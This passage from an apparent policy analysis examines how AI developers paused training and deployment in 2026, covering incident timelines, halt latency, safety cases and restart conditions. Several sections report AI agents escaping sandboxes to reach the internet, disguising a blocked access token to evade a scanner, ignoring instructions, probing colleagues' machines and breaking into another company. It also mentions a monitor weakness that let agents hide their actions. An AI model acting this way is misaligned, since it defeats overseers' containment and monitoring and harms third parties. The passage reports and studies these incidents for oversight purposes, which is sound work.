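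OpenAI hasn't said whether this was a highest-priority alert, though a model that gets onto the internet from a closed environment seems to qualify. If it was, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes unless they could show that the alert was false, which it wasn't. Even if the 30 minutes began only when the reviewer acknowledged the alert, the run went on for about two hours past the deadline.

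The August rule called for a stop when there was doubt, but a written default has little effect if work continues whenever people hesitate. This mismatch seems to have caused the confusion. Staff expected software to stop the run, and when it didn't, some of them may have taken this as a sign that the run was allowed to continue.

According to OpenAI, the model used its access to send questions to a public chatbot. A model attacking another company could do much more damage in two and a half hours.

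A rehearsal might have exposed this problem. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI promised regular drills to test the company's response under the pressures of its business and culture, as SD Times reported at the time in *OpenAI creates a framework for understanding and dealing with the risks*. In the 2025 version, OpenAI made drills a lower priority and favoured continuous red-teaming, which means attacking its own safeguards to find weaknesses. Red-teaming can show whether a model can get out of its environment, but it won't necessarily show whether the person on call at a weekend, such as on Sunday 20 September 2026, knows that they are allowed to stop the run.

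### Detecting, deciding and halting

The time a model has to do harm after it starts to misbehave is the sum of three parts:

- *T* = *T*(detect) + *T*(decide) + *T*(halt).

OpenAI has since built a central stop that it says halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to NDTV. This limits only the last part, the time between the decision and the halt. The next table shows what difference the stop could have made in September, alone and together with a faster decision.

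| | Detect | Decide | Halt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 15 minutes | About 2 hours 33 minutes, including the halt | | About 2 hours 48 minutes |
| Same decision time, with the central stop | 15 minutes | Up to 2 hours 33 minutes | 35 seconds | Up to about 2 hours 48 minutes |
| Decision at the 30-minute limit, with the central stop | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | About 46 minutes |
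| Automatic decision, with the central stop | 15 minutes | None | 35 seconds | About 16 minutes |

OpenAI's account doesn't separate the time staff spent deciding from the time they spent shutting the run down. If they were mostly deciding, as the mention of confusion suggests, the central stop would have saved very little time, because it speeds up only the shutdown.

Pausing a run before anyone has to decide would save far more time. In guidelines at the end of September, OpenAI recommended a priority alert that calls the person on duty and automatically pauses the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Staff would still have to make a judgement, but the run would already be paused.

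With an automatic pause, every false alarm stops some work. Suppose a run sets off ten alerts a week, nine of them false, and staff need half an hour to clear each one. False alarms would then stop the run for four and a half hours a week, or just under 3% of its running time. OpenAI already accepts a much larger overhead for the monitoring itself. Automatic pauses would take up much more time only if false alarms were far more common than this, or if the run were slow to restart.

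Detection may work better than the other two parts, at least for conspicuous misbehaviour. Business Today reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in through its new monitoring. The replay triggered an alert about 30 minutes after the point when the agents escaped their environment, and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. Staff could have used their full half hour and still stopped the agents more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI designed this monitoring after the break-in and knew what kind of behaviour it had missed, so the replay was an easier test than a new incident would be. The replay also tested only whether an alert would come, and in September the problems began after the alert.

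OpenAI's framework governs only one of these three times, the time to decide, and only in part. It specifies who makes final decisions about a model, but not how long those decisions may take. It mentions target response times only in an appendix of example safeguards, without figures. The 30-minute limits come from a company post, and OpenAI could lengthen them without revising the framework or asking the board. Anthropic's policy sets deadlines for publishing risk analyses, but none for detecting misbehaviour or stopping a run.

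OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers models that fall under Californian and European law. It doesn't fill the gap either, because its risk processes mostly exclude models still in training. They apply to models OpenAI has released and, for some risks, to models in internal use.

OpenAI may close this gap. It was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and it plans to bring its new safeguards together there. The framework could set a maximum total time, such as one hour from first detection to halt, and leave out the operational details, which engineers need to change often. Any later change to the time limit would be public and dated.

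### Safety cases for training

OpenAI has been moving towards using safety cases to decide whether training may continue. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and describe them as arguments about whether a system is safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. This matters for pauses because a developer that needs a safety case for training has to stop training when it doesn't have one.

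The guidelines OpenAI outlined at the end of September apply this to reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express, they have three parts, and together these make up a chain of claims:

- Alignment training makes the model unlikely to attempt anything harmful. Developers should avoid rewarding cheating, and should track whether a model can tell that someone is testing it, with set limits beyond which training can't proceed.
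- Containment means that a model which does try is unlikely to get out. OpenAI recommends attacking the environment with saved versions of the model in training, to find the gaps before the model does.
- Monitoring means that if a model gets out anyway, staff find out and stop it in time. OpenAI also recommends records that nobody can alter afterwards, so that investigators can trust them.

Such a chain is attractive because the chances multiply. Suppose a model tries to escape in one run out of 10, one attempt in 20 succeeds, and the monitors miss one escape in 10. If the three are independent, an escape goes unnoticed in one run out of 2,000. But they probably aren't independent, since a model skilled enough to escape may also be skilled at hiding. If the monitors miss half of the successful escapes, the figure rises to one run in 400. Just multiplying separate test results could therefore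 understate the risk by a factor of five, and a good safety case has to include reasons why the same model wouldn't defeat several protections at once.

The September incident shows how a safety case can work as a trigger. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as writing that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false, though monitoring did detect the access. OpenAI no longer had a valid safety case for the run, so it stopped the run and then paused other work with its most capable models. It could act on the false assumption without establishing whether the model had crossed a capability threshold or debating whether the incident was serious.

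This works only if the developer states its assumptions precisely enough for an incident to show that they are false, as with "the model can't reach the internet." An assumption that the model is "generally well behaved" is too vague, because it could be consistent with almost any incident.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The September guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

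*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required staff to link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. How much protection this adds depends on who approves the safety cases, especially whether they are independent of the team that wants to run the job.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out a broader process with three stages: research in closed environments, use by employees, and release to customers. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model can't advance without a safety review. The evidence OpenAI needs depends on the stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, it relies mostly on containment and monitoring. Once employees start using the model, they give it much wider access, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own behaviour.

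In effect, a model stays at its current stage until someone makes the case for moving it to the next, so the process implies a pause between stages. It is less clear how the process would catch a model that becomes dangerous within a stage, such as halfway through a long training run. OpenAI would then have to rely on the safety case for the run, its monitors, or a capability test during training. OpenAI also writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This sounds more optional than the group's role in the 2025 framework, under which it assesses the safeguards for every covered deployment.

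### What has to be true before work resumes

The companies' conditions for starting or resuming work differ a lot in how easy they are to check. The next table shows how easily an inspector with full access to the company could check them.

| Condition | Could the inspector check it? |
|---|---|
| Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk (OpenAI's framework) | Not without first deciding how much is sufficient |
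| "More evidence of alignment" (OpenAI, August, for its largest planned run) | Barely, since almost any new favourable test is more evidence |
| OpenAI has "validated that the gap is resolved" (September) | Yes, for the gap that OpenAI knows about |
| OpenAI has "performed additional red-teaming" (September) | Yes, but the condition is that the testing took place, not that the system passed |
| A "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" (Anthropic, when it is in the lead) | Only by judging the argument |

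OpenAI has a procedure for deciding whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For each way a model could cause such harm, staff identify safeguards, a way to measure how well each one works, and a threshold it has to reach. The Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results together with the model's capabilities, the remaining risks and the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI can check the safeguards against these thresholds internally, but it doesn't publish the thresholds in the framework or explain how it concludes from the passed thresholds that the risk is sufficiently small. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group's task as advising whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", which is no easier to check.

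A restart condition could be much more specific. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model has less than a probability *p* of escaping on any one attempt. If red-teamers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the developer can claim this with 95% confidence when

- (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, or roughly *n* ≥ 3/*p*.

A limit of 1 successful escape in 100 attempts requires about 300 attempts with no escapes, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000. OpenAI could plausibly run that many, because it now has teams of its strongest models attack its research systems continuously. The condition for ending the pause would then be "3,000 attempts and no escapes" instead of "additional red-teaming", and one successful escape would keep the pause in force.

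However, the formula favours the developer. Three thousand variations on the same idea aren't independent attempts, and the next model may be better at escaping than the ones that did the testing. The testers are themselves models, and they might not try as hard as they can. A developer under pressure to restart could also choose easier attacks. A precise condition can therefore be met while the system is still unsafe, so it is probably best to require a broader judgement as well as a number.

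After the Hugging Face break-in in 2026, OpenAI strengthened its research systems and reviewed its paused workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It believed that its conditions for restarting were met, but the September escape showed that at least one was not. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the earlier upgrades had proved insufficient. The expanded monitoring did catch the breach within minutes, so the work had still resumed in a safer state than before.

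Restarting one workload at a time let OpenAI resume low-risk work early. The company moved safety and alignment research to the new secure environments first, which avoids holding up work that might end the pause. But a pause like this has no clear end. In mid-August, some Astra training was running and much of it wasn't, so it would have been accurate to say either that OpenAI had paused or that it hadn't.

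OpenAI also abandoned the training of the model that had escaped in September rather than resume it, even though, by its own account, the training process had already penalised the behaviour correctly. No rule in the framework required this. The decision was expensive but probably wise, because fixing the environment wouldn't change what the model had already learned.

### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. OpenAI has put this burden in different places:

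| Rule | Who has to make the case | What happens in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit halt at Critical | Whoever thinks the model has crossed the threshold | Work continues |
| 30-minute rule | Whoever thinks the alert is false | The activity stops |
| Review between stages | Whoever wants the model to advance | The model stays where it is |

The newer rules are stricter. OpenAI's 30 November proposal for industry-wide limits follows the same principle. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

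OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests, to tell when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower figures. This trigger would be unusually precise, but InfoCom, again citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the limit, and its developer would not have to prove anything.

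Requiring the developer to justify restarting is also less effective when the executives who judge that justification must answer for the losses the pause causes. OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards.

One remedy is to make it easier to stop than to start again. OpenAI has partly done this, because its staff can pause an activity within half an hour on their own authority. It could also allow only someone outside the research team to lift the pause, and require a written reason to be sent to the board's committee. Leadership would still control the outcome, but the board would learn of a doubtful restart in time to reverse it.

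### Whether a pause has a minimum length

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy sets a minimum length for a pause. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in August that staff couldn't proceed with their work until the new requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site, which cites OpenAI's November post. Anthropic specified six weeks for its delay in pre-training, but presented the delay as a matter of pace rather than a response to an incident.

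In principle, a pause should end on a condition rather than a date, because the danger doesn't disappear after a fixed number of days. But people who want to restart can rush the tests or interpret the results too favorably. A minimum length reduces this temptation. If work can't resume for 14 days, finishing the tests in three doesn't bring the restart forward, and the testers can use the remaining time to look for a second gap.

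But a long minimum could make people slower to stop. An engineer who knows that pressing the button will halt training for two weeks will want to be very sure first, but the 30-minute rule depends on staff acting while they are still unsure. A minimum therefore makes more sense for broad pauses that leadership orders after a confirmed failure, such as the one in September. When staff stop a single run because of an alert, they should be able to restart it as soon as they show that the alert was false.

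## Pauses that laboratories have carried out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed at least twelve pauses in 2026, counting each stop with its own scope separately. Seven were OpenAI's, four were Anthropic's and one was Meta's. Some overlapped, and four of OpenAI's were parts of one slowdown between July and September. Where the last column of the table has "none", the company's own account is the only evidence of the pause.

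| Date (2026) | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Framework clause invoked | Length | Basis for restart | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | Internal use of one long-running model | Not stated | The model got round its security limits | None | Not disclosed | Replay tests of new safeguards | None |
| OpenAI, July | Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use internet-capable tools | Runs without such tools | Hugging Face break-in | None | Varied by workload | Review of each workload | Of the break-in, not the stop |
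| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Other research, customer products | Break-in, early evidence about Astra | None | Two weeks | Hardened systems, wider monitoring | None |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work below a new security standard | Astra work that met it | Possible Critical cyber capability | Critical threshold | Varied; much still paused on 18 August | Move to compliant systems | None |
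| OpenAI, until 28 August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Need for more evidence of alignment | Unclear | Start not disclosed | New safety and security requirements met | None |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use with the most capable models | Less capable models | A model reached the internet | None; a safety case had failed | Up to 11 days | Fixes, then simulated attacks | None |
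| OpenAI, 28 September | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | Unauthorised behaviour | None reported | No end reported | None reported | None |
| Anthropic, July to August | Some training of unreleased models, external cyber evaluations | Other training | Unauthorised actions in tests | None reported | Several weeks | Not reported | None |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Models already on sale | Misuse filters below standard | None reported | Open | Better filters | None |
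| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | Limited internal use | More testing and monitoring needed | None reported | Not disclosed | Not reported | None |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pre-training of the next frontier model | Work on existing models | A higher safety standard | None reported | At least six weeks | Satisfactory progress by January | None |
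| Meta, by mid-September | Release of a Muse model | Not reported | Safety and security concerns | None reported | Not reported | Not reported | None |

### The long-running model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the earliest case. OpenAI had built a model to work on its own for very long periods and let some staff use it under monitoring. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment that should have kept it off the internet, and then made the submission. On another occasion, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran.

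OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions instead of single actions. To decide whether staff could use the model again, it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

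It gave no figures, and its definition of low severity is fairly broad. In one of the missed cases, the model tried without a good reason to get into machines belonging to other OpenAI employees. In another, it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, and failed only because the command timed out. Neither did much damage, but both are the kind of behaviour that had led to the pause.

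OpenAI published this account on 20 July, several weeks after it had begun restoring access. A day later it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to the timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had repaired the safeguards around staff use of one model, but its monitoring still didn't cover every research run that used tools, as it admitted in August. A laboratory can use a pause to fix the system where a problem appeared and still leave a similar weakness in another system.

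Fortune reported in August that OpenAI was pausing aspects of AI development over safety for the first time. This can be the first such pause only if "development" means training, because the pause on internal use came earlier.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's next pause was broader but probably shorter. The company halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI says it restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the workloads one by one. It gave no dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the broadest part of the pause lasted. OpenAI (2026) reported on 28 July that it had also deactivated and encrypted the research prototype that took part in the break-in and restricted researchers' access to it.

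The two-week pause in reinforcement learning got more attention. On 18 August, OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. On 1 September, it described the same two weeks as a response to the break-in alone.

The dates favour the second version. OpenAI's August post describes the two-week pause as finished, so it must have started by about 4 August. OpenAI didn't conclude that Astra might be Critical until the evening of 6 August. Unless "two weeks" is a loose figure, the pause began before OpenAI reached that conclusion, so the formal finding under the framework couldn't have triggered it, though early test results could still have influenced it.

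In September, OpenAI presented the pause as an example of a different and much more general promise, to slow or stop work whenever going ahead "would pose an unacceptable safety risk". That promise includes no threshold or test. OpenAI added that the pause "did not halt all research".

### Astra and the Critical clause

Only one pause clearly followed from a written threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI began pausing work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

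OpenAI can end its framework's explicit halt for Critical models by specifying adequate safeguards, but the implied pause lasts until those safeguards work. The next table lists what OpenAI disclosed before Astra's September rollout.

| Date | OpenAI's view of Astra | On hold | Still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 August or earlier | No public finding | Certain Astra training, within the two-week pause | Other research |
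| 7 August | Might be Critical | Astra work without the new controls | Astra work with them |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | "A significant number" of workloads, and the largest planned run | Some Astra training and evaluation |
| 28 August | Might be Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | The largest run, which OpenAI had just restarted |
| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | The largest run, and preparations for release |

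Read literally, the explicit clause did not require OpenAI to halt development of Astra in August, and probably did not in September either. The clause covers models that are Critical, and in August OpenAI had said only that Astra might be. By the time it designated Astra Critical, it believed the safeguards were good enough for release, so it had presumably specified them too. If the clause had applied from 7 August, OpenAI would have broken it, because the company never reported that all development of Astra had stopped.

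The formal designation mattered little to the timing of the largest run, which OpenAI restarted on 28 August, four days before it called Astra Critical. The run was apparently for a future version of Astra, which OpenAI could expect to be at least as capable. It's also unclear whether OpenAI had interrupted a run or just put off starting one. In August it wrote of a "planned" run that remained on hold, but in September it wrote of a run it had "previously paused" and "restarted".

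The implied pause fits OpenAI's conduct better. In September the company summarised its framework similarly, as requiring "stronger safeguards during development and before release", and didn't mention a halt. The fit isn't perfect, though, because on 7 August OpenAI wrote that it was still implementing the controls and still pausing the work that fell short. Some Astra work had therefore probably been running without protections that OpenAI now considered necessary. Outsiders also can't tell whether the work that continued met the framework's standard or only OpenAI's new internal one.

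Fortune wrote on 18 August that the framework "had committed OpenAI to pausing model development once that threshold was reached". The framework does contain that commitment, but Fortune left out how easily the pause can end. It also reported that OpenAI had already determined that Astra was Critical, which OpenAI didn't do until two weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) was more accurate in reporting that OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

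The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* describes OpenAI's earlier tightening of biology controls, when its models "neared the top bar", as a precedent for the framework "biting". According to OpenAI, that episode occurred in June 2025 and involved the High threshold, the lower of the two. OpenAI responded by strengthening safeguards and didn't report a pause, so the episode is a precedent for the if-then rule in general but not for stopping work.

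The framework did have some effect in August, because it gave OpenAI a threshold to report against. OpenAI told the public within a day of deciding that Astra might have crossed it. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. It is hard to say how much of the slowdown would have happened anyway, because the company had been tightening its research systems since the break-in. The framework explains why OpenAI singled out Astra, but not why it had already paused other training.

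### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's pause after 20 September was the broadest of the twelve. The company first stopped the run in which a model had reached the internet. Business Standard quotes it as saying that it then stopped "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model rather than training it.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that work resumed on 1 October. Eleven days earlier, on 20 September, OpenAI had stopped only one run. It decided on the wider pause later, and the decision was public by 27 September, so the wider pause could have lasted from 4 to 11 days.

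OpenAI used the time to have teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These findings are good evidence that the pause was useful, because the other routes would still have been open if OpenAI had fixed only the gap the September model used and restarted the next day.

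The evidence for restarting is less reassuring. OpenAI wrote that it had found no way onto the internet that its agents could "trivially exploit" without the monitors noticing. That wording doesn't rule out routes that take some effort or routes that the monitors would notice. An escape that the monitors notice may be acceptable if staff end it quickly, but in September staff knew about the escape for more than two hours before they stopped the run. OpenAI says it has since improved its shutdown systems. It disclosed all of this on 23 October, 22 days after restarting, so outsiders couldn't question the decision before it took effect.

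On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, a follow-up to Astra. According to KTVU, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The halt applied to deployment and didn't necessarily affect training.

Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of cases and Astra in none. Either the next version behaved worse or the earlier tests had missed something. Either way, good results from one version don't justify releasing the next.

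### Anthropic's summer pause

Anthropic disclosed its first pause on 31 August. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity test. Anthropic's own post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a narrower pause. The company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks, so other training may well have continued.

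Anthropic also slowed down by reassigning staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, pre-training researchers took on security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. That is a better restart condition than a date, though it applied to the staff and not to the models. Nolan writes that the transfers began in April, so the July incidents can't have been their only cause.

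On 14 August, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic had probably already stopped some of its own training by then. If "several weeks" means at least three, a pause that began after the late-July reports and ended by 31 August must have been under way on 14 August.

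The two positions are compatible, because a company can choose to pause some work when no rule requires it. Both companies had apparently paused some reinforcement learning that summer, but only one had said so. Axios concluded at the time that the two leading laboratories were "publicly diverging" on how to manage safety risks. Comparing companies by the pauses they announce can therefore be misleading.

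### Anthropic's decisions of 30 November

Anthropic announced three delays at once on 30 November, and press reports partly merged them:

- It had recently held back the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. These were not yet at the standard it thought more capable models needed.
- It had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.
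- It moved pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

The six-week delay applies to pre-training, as Mathur reports. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes it as a delay to the model's release, but quotations in the same article show that the release hold depends on the classifiers and has no fixed length. The difference matters because a release hold applies to a finished model, which Anthropic already has to protect, while a pre-training delay postpones the creation of a new one.

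The release hold also has limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had kept releasing new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its strongest model lines.

Anthropic gave the most detail about the pre-training delay. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, began replacing outside software with its own, and is now checking whether major algorithmic advances are safe and easy to monitor before using them in training. It also says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers that number typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry, which suggests that other developers have just as much to fix, though he probably meant it to reassure.

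Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It hasn't committed to any particular result, so almost any result could count as satisfactory. Still, this is the only pause in the table that a company announced with a planned minimum length and without being prompted by an incident or a worrying test result.

Amodei accepts these delays to particular models but doesn't see them as a step towards halting the whole field. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

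### Meta, Google and xAI

Much less is known about other developers. According to a September report from ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so he had some reason to present it as proof that companies can manage on their own.

KTVU's timeline includes break-ins by Google's and Meta's models during tests, but no pause at either company in response. Google disclosed in September, and only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May. Google could have paused work during those four months without anyone outside the company knowing. xAI doesn't appear in the timeline.

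### What set the pauses off

The twelve cases divide unevenly by cause:

| Main cause | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| A written threshold | 1 | Astra work below the new security standard |
| An incident | 5 | OpenAI's long-running model, tool-using research, two-week pause and September pause; Anthropic's summer pause |
| Management's judgement | 6 | OpenAI's largest run and GPT-6.1 Astra; Anthropic's three November delays; Meta's Muse model |

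OpenAI's largest run is the hardest case to classify. OpenAI held it back to gather "more evidence of alignment", which no clause required, but the new security requirements the run had to meet came partly from the suspicion about Astra. If it counts as a threshold case, there are two among the twelve. If the four parts of OpenAI's summer slowdown count as one pause, there are nine cases, and only that pause was even partly due to a threshold.

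By this count, the if-then rule has a weak record of stopping work. The frameworks mostly describe what a developer should do when tests show a dangerous capability, but in 2026 companies mostly stopped because a model had already done something it shouldn't have, or because executives decided to. A framework can succeed without any pause if it leads the developer to build safeguards in time, so the count is weak evidence of how well frameworks work overall. Incidents are probably over-represented, since a company that has broken into somebody else's systems has to explain what it did next.

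Pressure from staff and competitors may have contributed to the pauses. After the summer's incidents, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. Nolan reports that some people in the industry saw the training pauses as a direct result. She also thinks the two companies now seem to be competing to look more attentive to safety. Based on the dates above, Anthropic's summer pause had probably begun before OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, so the announcement is unlikely to have caused it, though it may have encouraged Anthropic to talk about it.

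A commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but asked for the next ones to come before any "absurd loss of control events". Anthropic's November delay roughly meets that request, but it doesn't address an objection from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards. He told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Only the stop on Astra work clearly followed from a published threshold, so by his standard the other eleven cases are a problem even if they were all wise.

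### What the pauses cost

Neither company has put a figure on its losses. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to release and internal deployment. The closest available figure comes from experts who spoke to Fortune, who estimated that investigating the Hugging Face break-in cost $4 million to $15 million in computing. That estimate excludes idle chips, lost sales and the time of the engineers who rebuilt the systems.

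The burden on Anthropic is easier to see in its staffing. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and in November it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. These moves may slow the company down for longer than the six weeks, but unlike halting a training run, they also get the safeguards built.

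Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened on 30 November, despite the delay. Scripps News put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion at about that time, so the rise was worth about $90 billion, far more than any plausible direct cost of waiting six weeks. At first sight, this suggests that investors can reward a company for slowing down.

But the share price was already volatile. Anthropic had reached a valuation of $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November, and had lost about 35% of that in less than two weeks, so a 7% move at one market opening was small by comparison. There had also been rumours over the weekend, which the company hadn't confirmed, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Investors may have been relieved to read that the delay wasn't caused by a security incident. They may also have liked the tighter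 protection of the model weights, which are among the company's most valuable assets. The announcement caused no immediate panic, but one morning of trading isn't enough to tell how investors would treat a six-month delay.

### What rests on the companies' word

Outsiders have confirmed some of the events that led to pauses, but not the pauses themselves. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident. In a separate pilot review, reported on 22 October, they found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified this. Neither the study nor the review established which training runs OpenAI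 had stopped, or for how long.

The companies' reasons are even harder to confirm than their dates. Only Anthropic can say whether it moved pre-training to January purely as a precaution or would have missed the November date anyway because the computing clusters weren't ready. The same doubt applies to any delay to work that had no published schedule. OpenAI had set no launch date for Astra, as The Next Web noted in August, so outsiders have no date to measure its delay against. Anthropic gave the original month for its next pre-training run when it announced the postponement.

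Anthropic's November delay may be the first that a third party can confirm. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access" to its models. If that access extends to the training schedule, the evaluators could tell the public whether Anthropic delays pre-training until January.

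## Withdrawing a model after release

Most of the pauses in 2026 withheld a model from customers who didn't have it yet. If a developer discovers a danger after launch, it needs to de-deploy the model, which means withdrawing or restricting a model already in use. Dangers can come to light this late because tests before release miss some of them, attackers find new ways around the safeguards, and other people build tools that make the model more capable than it was when the developer tested it.

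### Six measures, from a filter to deletion

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published in the same month as Anthropic's first policy, set out an early scheme for de-deployment. It listed five kinds of correction: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, restricting what people may use it for, and shutting it down. The approach came from cybersecurity, where a response team prepares for a break-in, watches for one, contains it and then restores service. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restated the scheme and stressed that it depends on thresholds for using each measure and on continuous logging.

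The measures look like this in rough order of severity:

| Measure | What it takes | How fast it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter filters or instructions | A filter that recognises the dangerous requests, or new standing instructions to the model | Hours for new instructions; up to 18 days for Fable 5's new filter |
| Removal of a feature or tool | A way to switch off, say, web browsing or fine-tuning without breaking the rest | Probably minutes to hours, if the developer built the switch in advance |
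| Limits on who has access, or how much | Knowledge of who the users are, and a list of those who keep access | Quick for known accounts, slow if the developer has to check identities first |
| Return to an earlier version | An earlier version that is safe, and enough computers to run it | About 24 hours for GPT-4o |
| Full suspension | Control over every service that offers the model | About a day for Fable 5 |
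| Deletion of the weights | Control over every copy, including backups | Deleting a file is quick, but finding every copy may not be |

The speeds for Fable 5 and GPT-4o come from real withdrawals, and the others are rough estimates. The order is also approximate, since tightly limiting everyone's use could disrupt customers more than reverting to last month's version.

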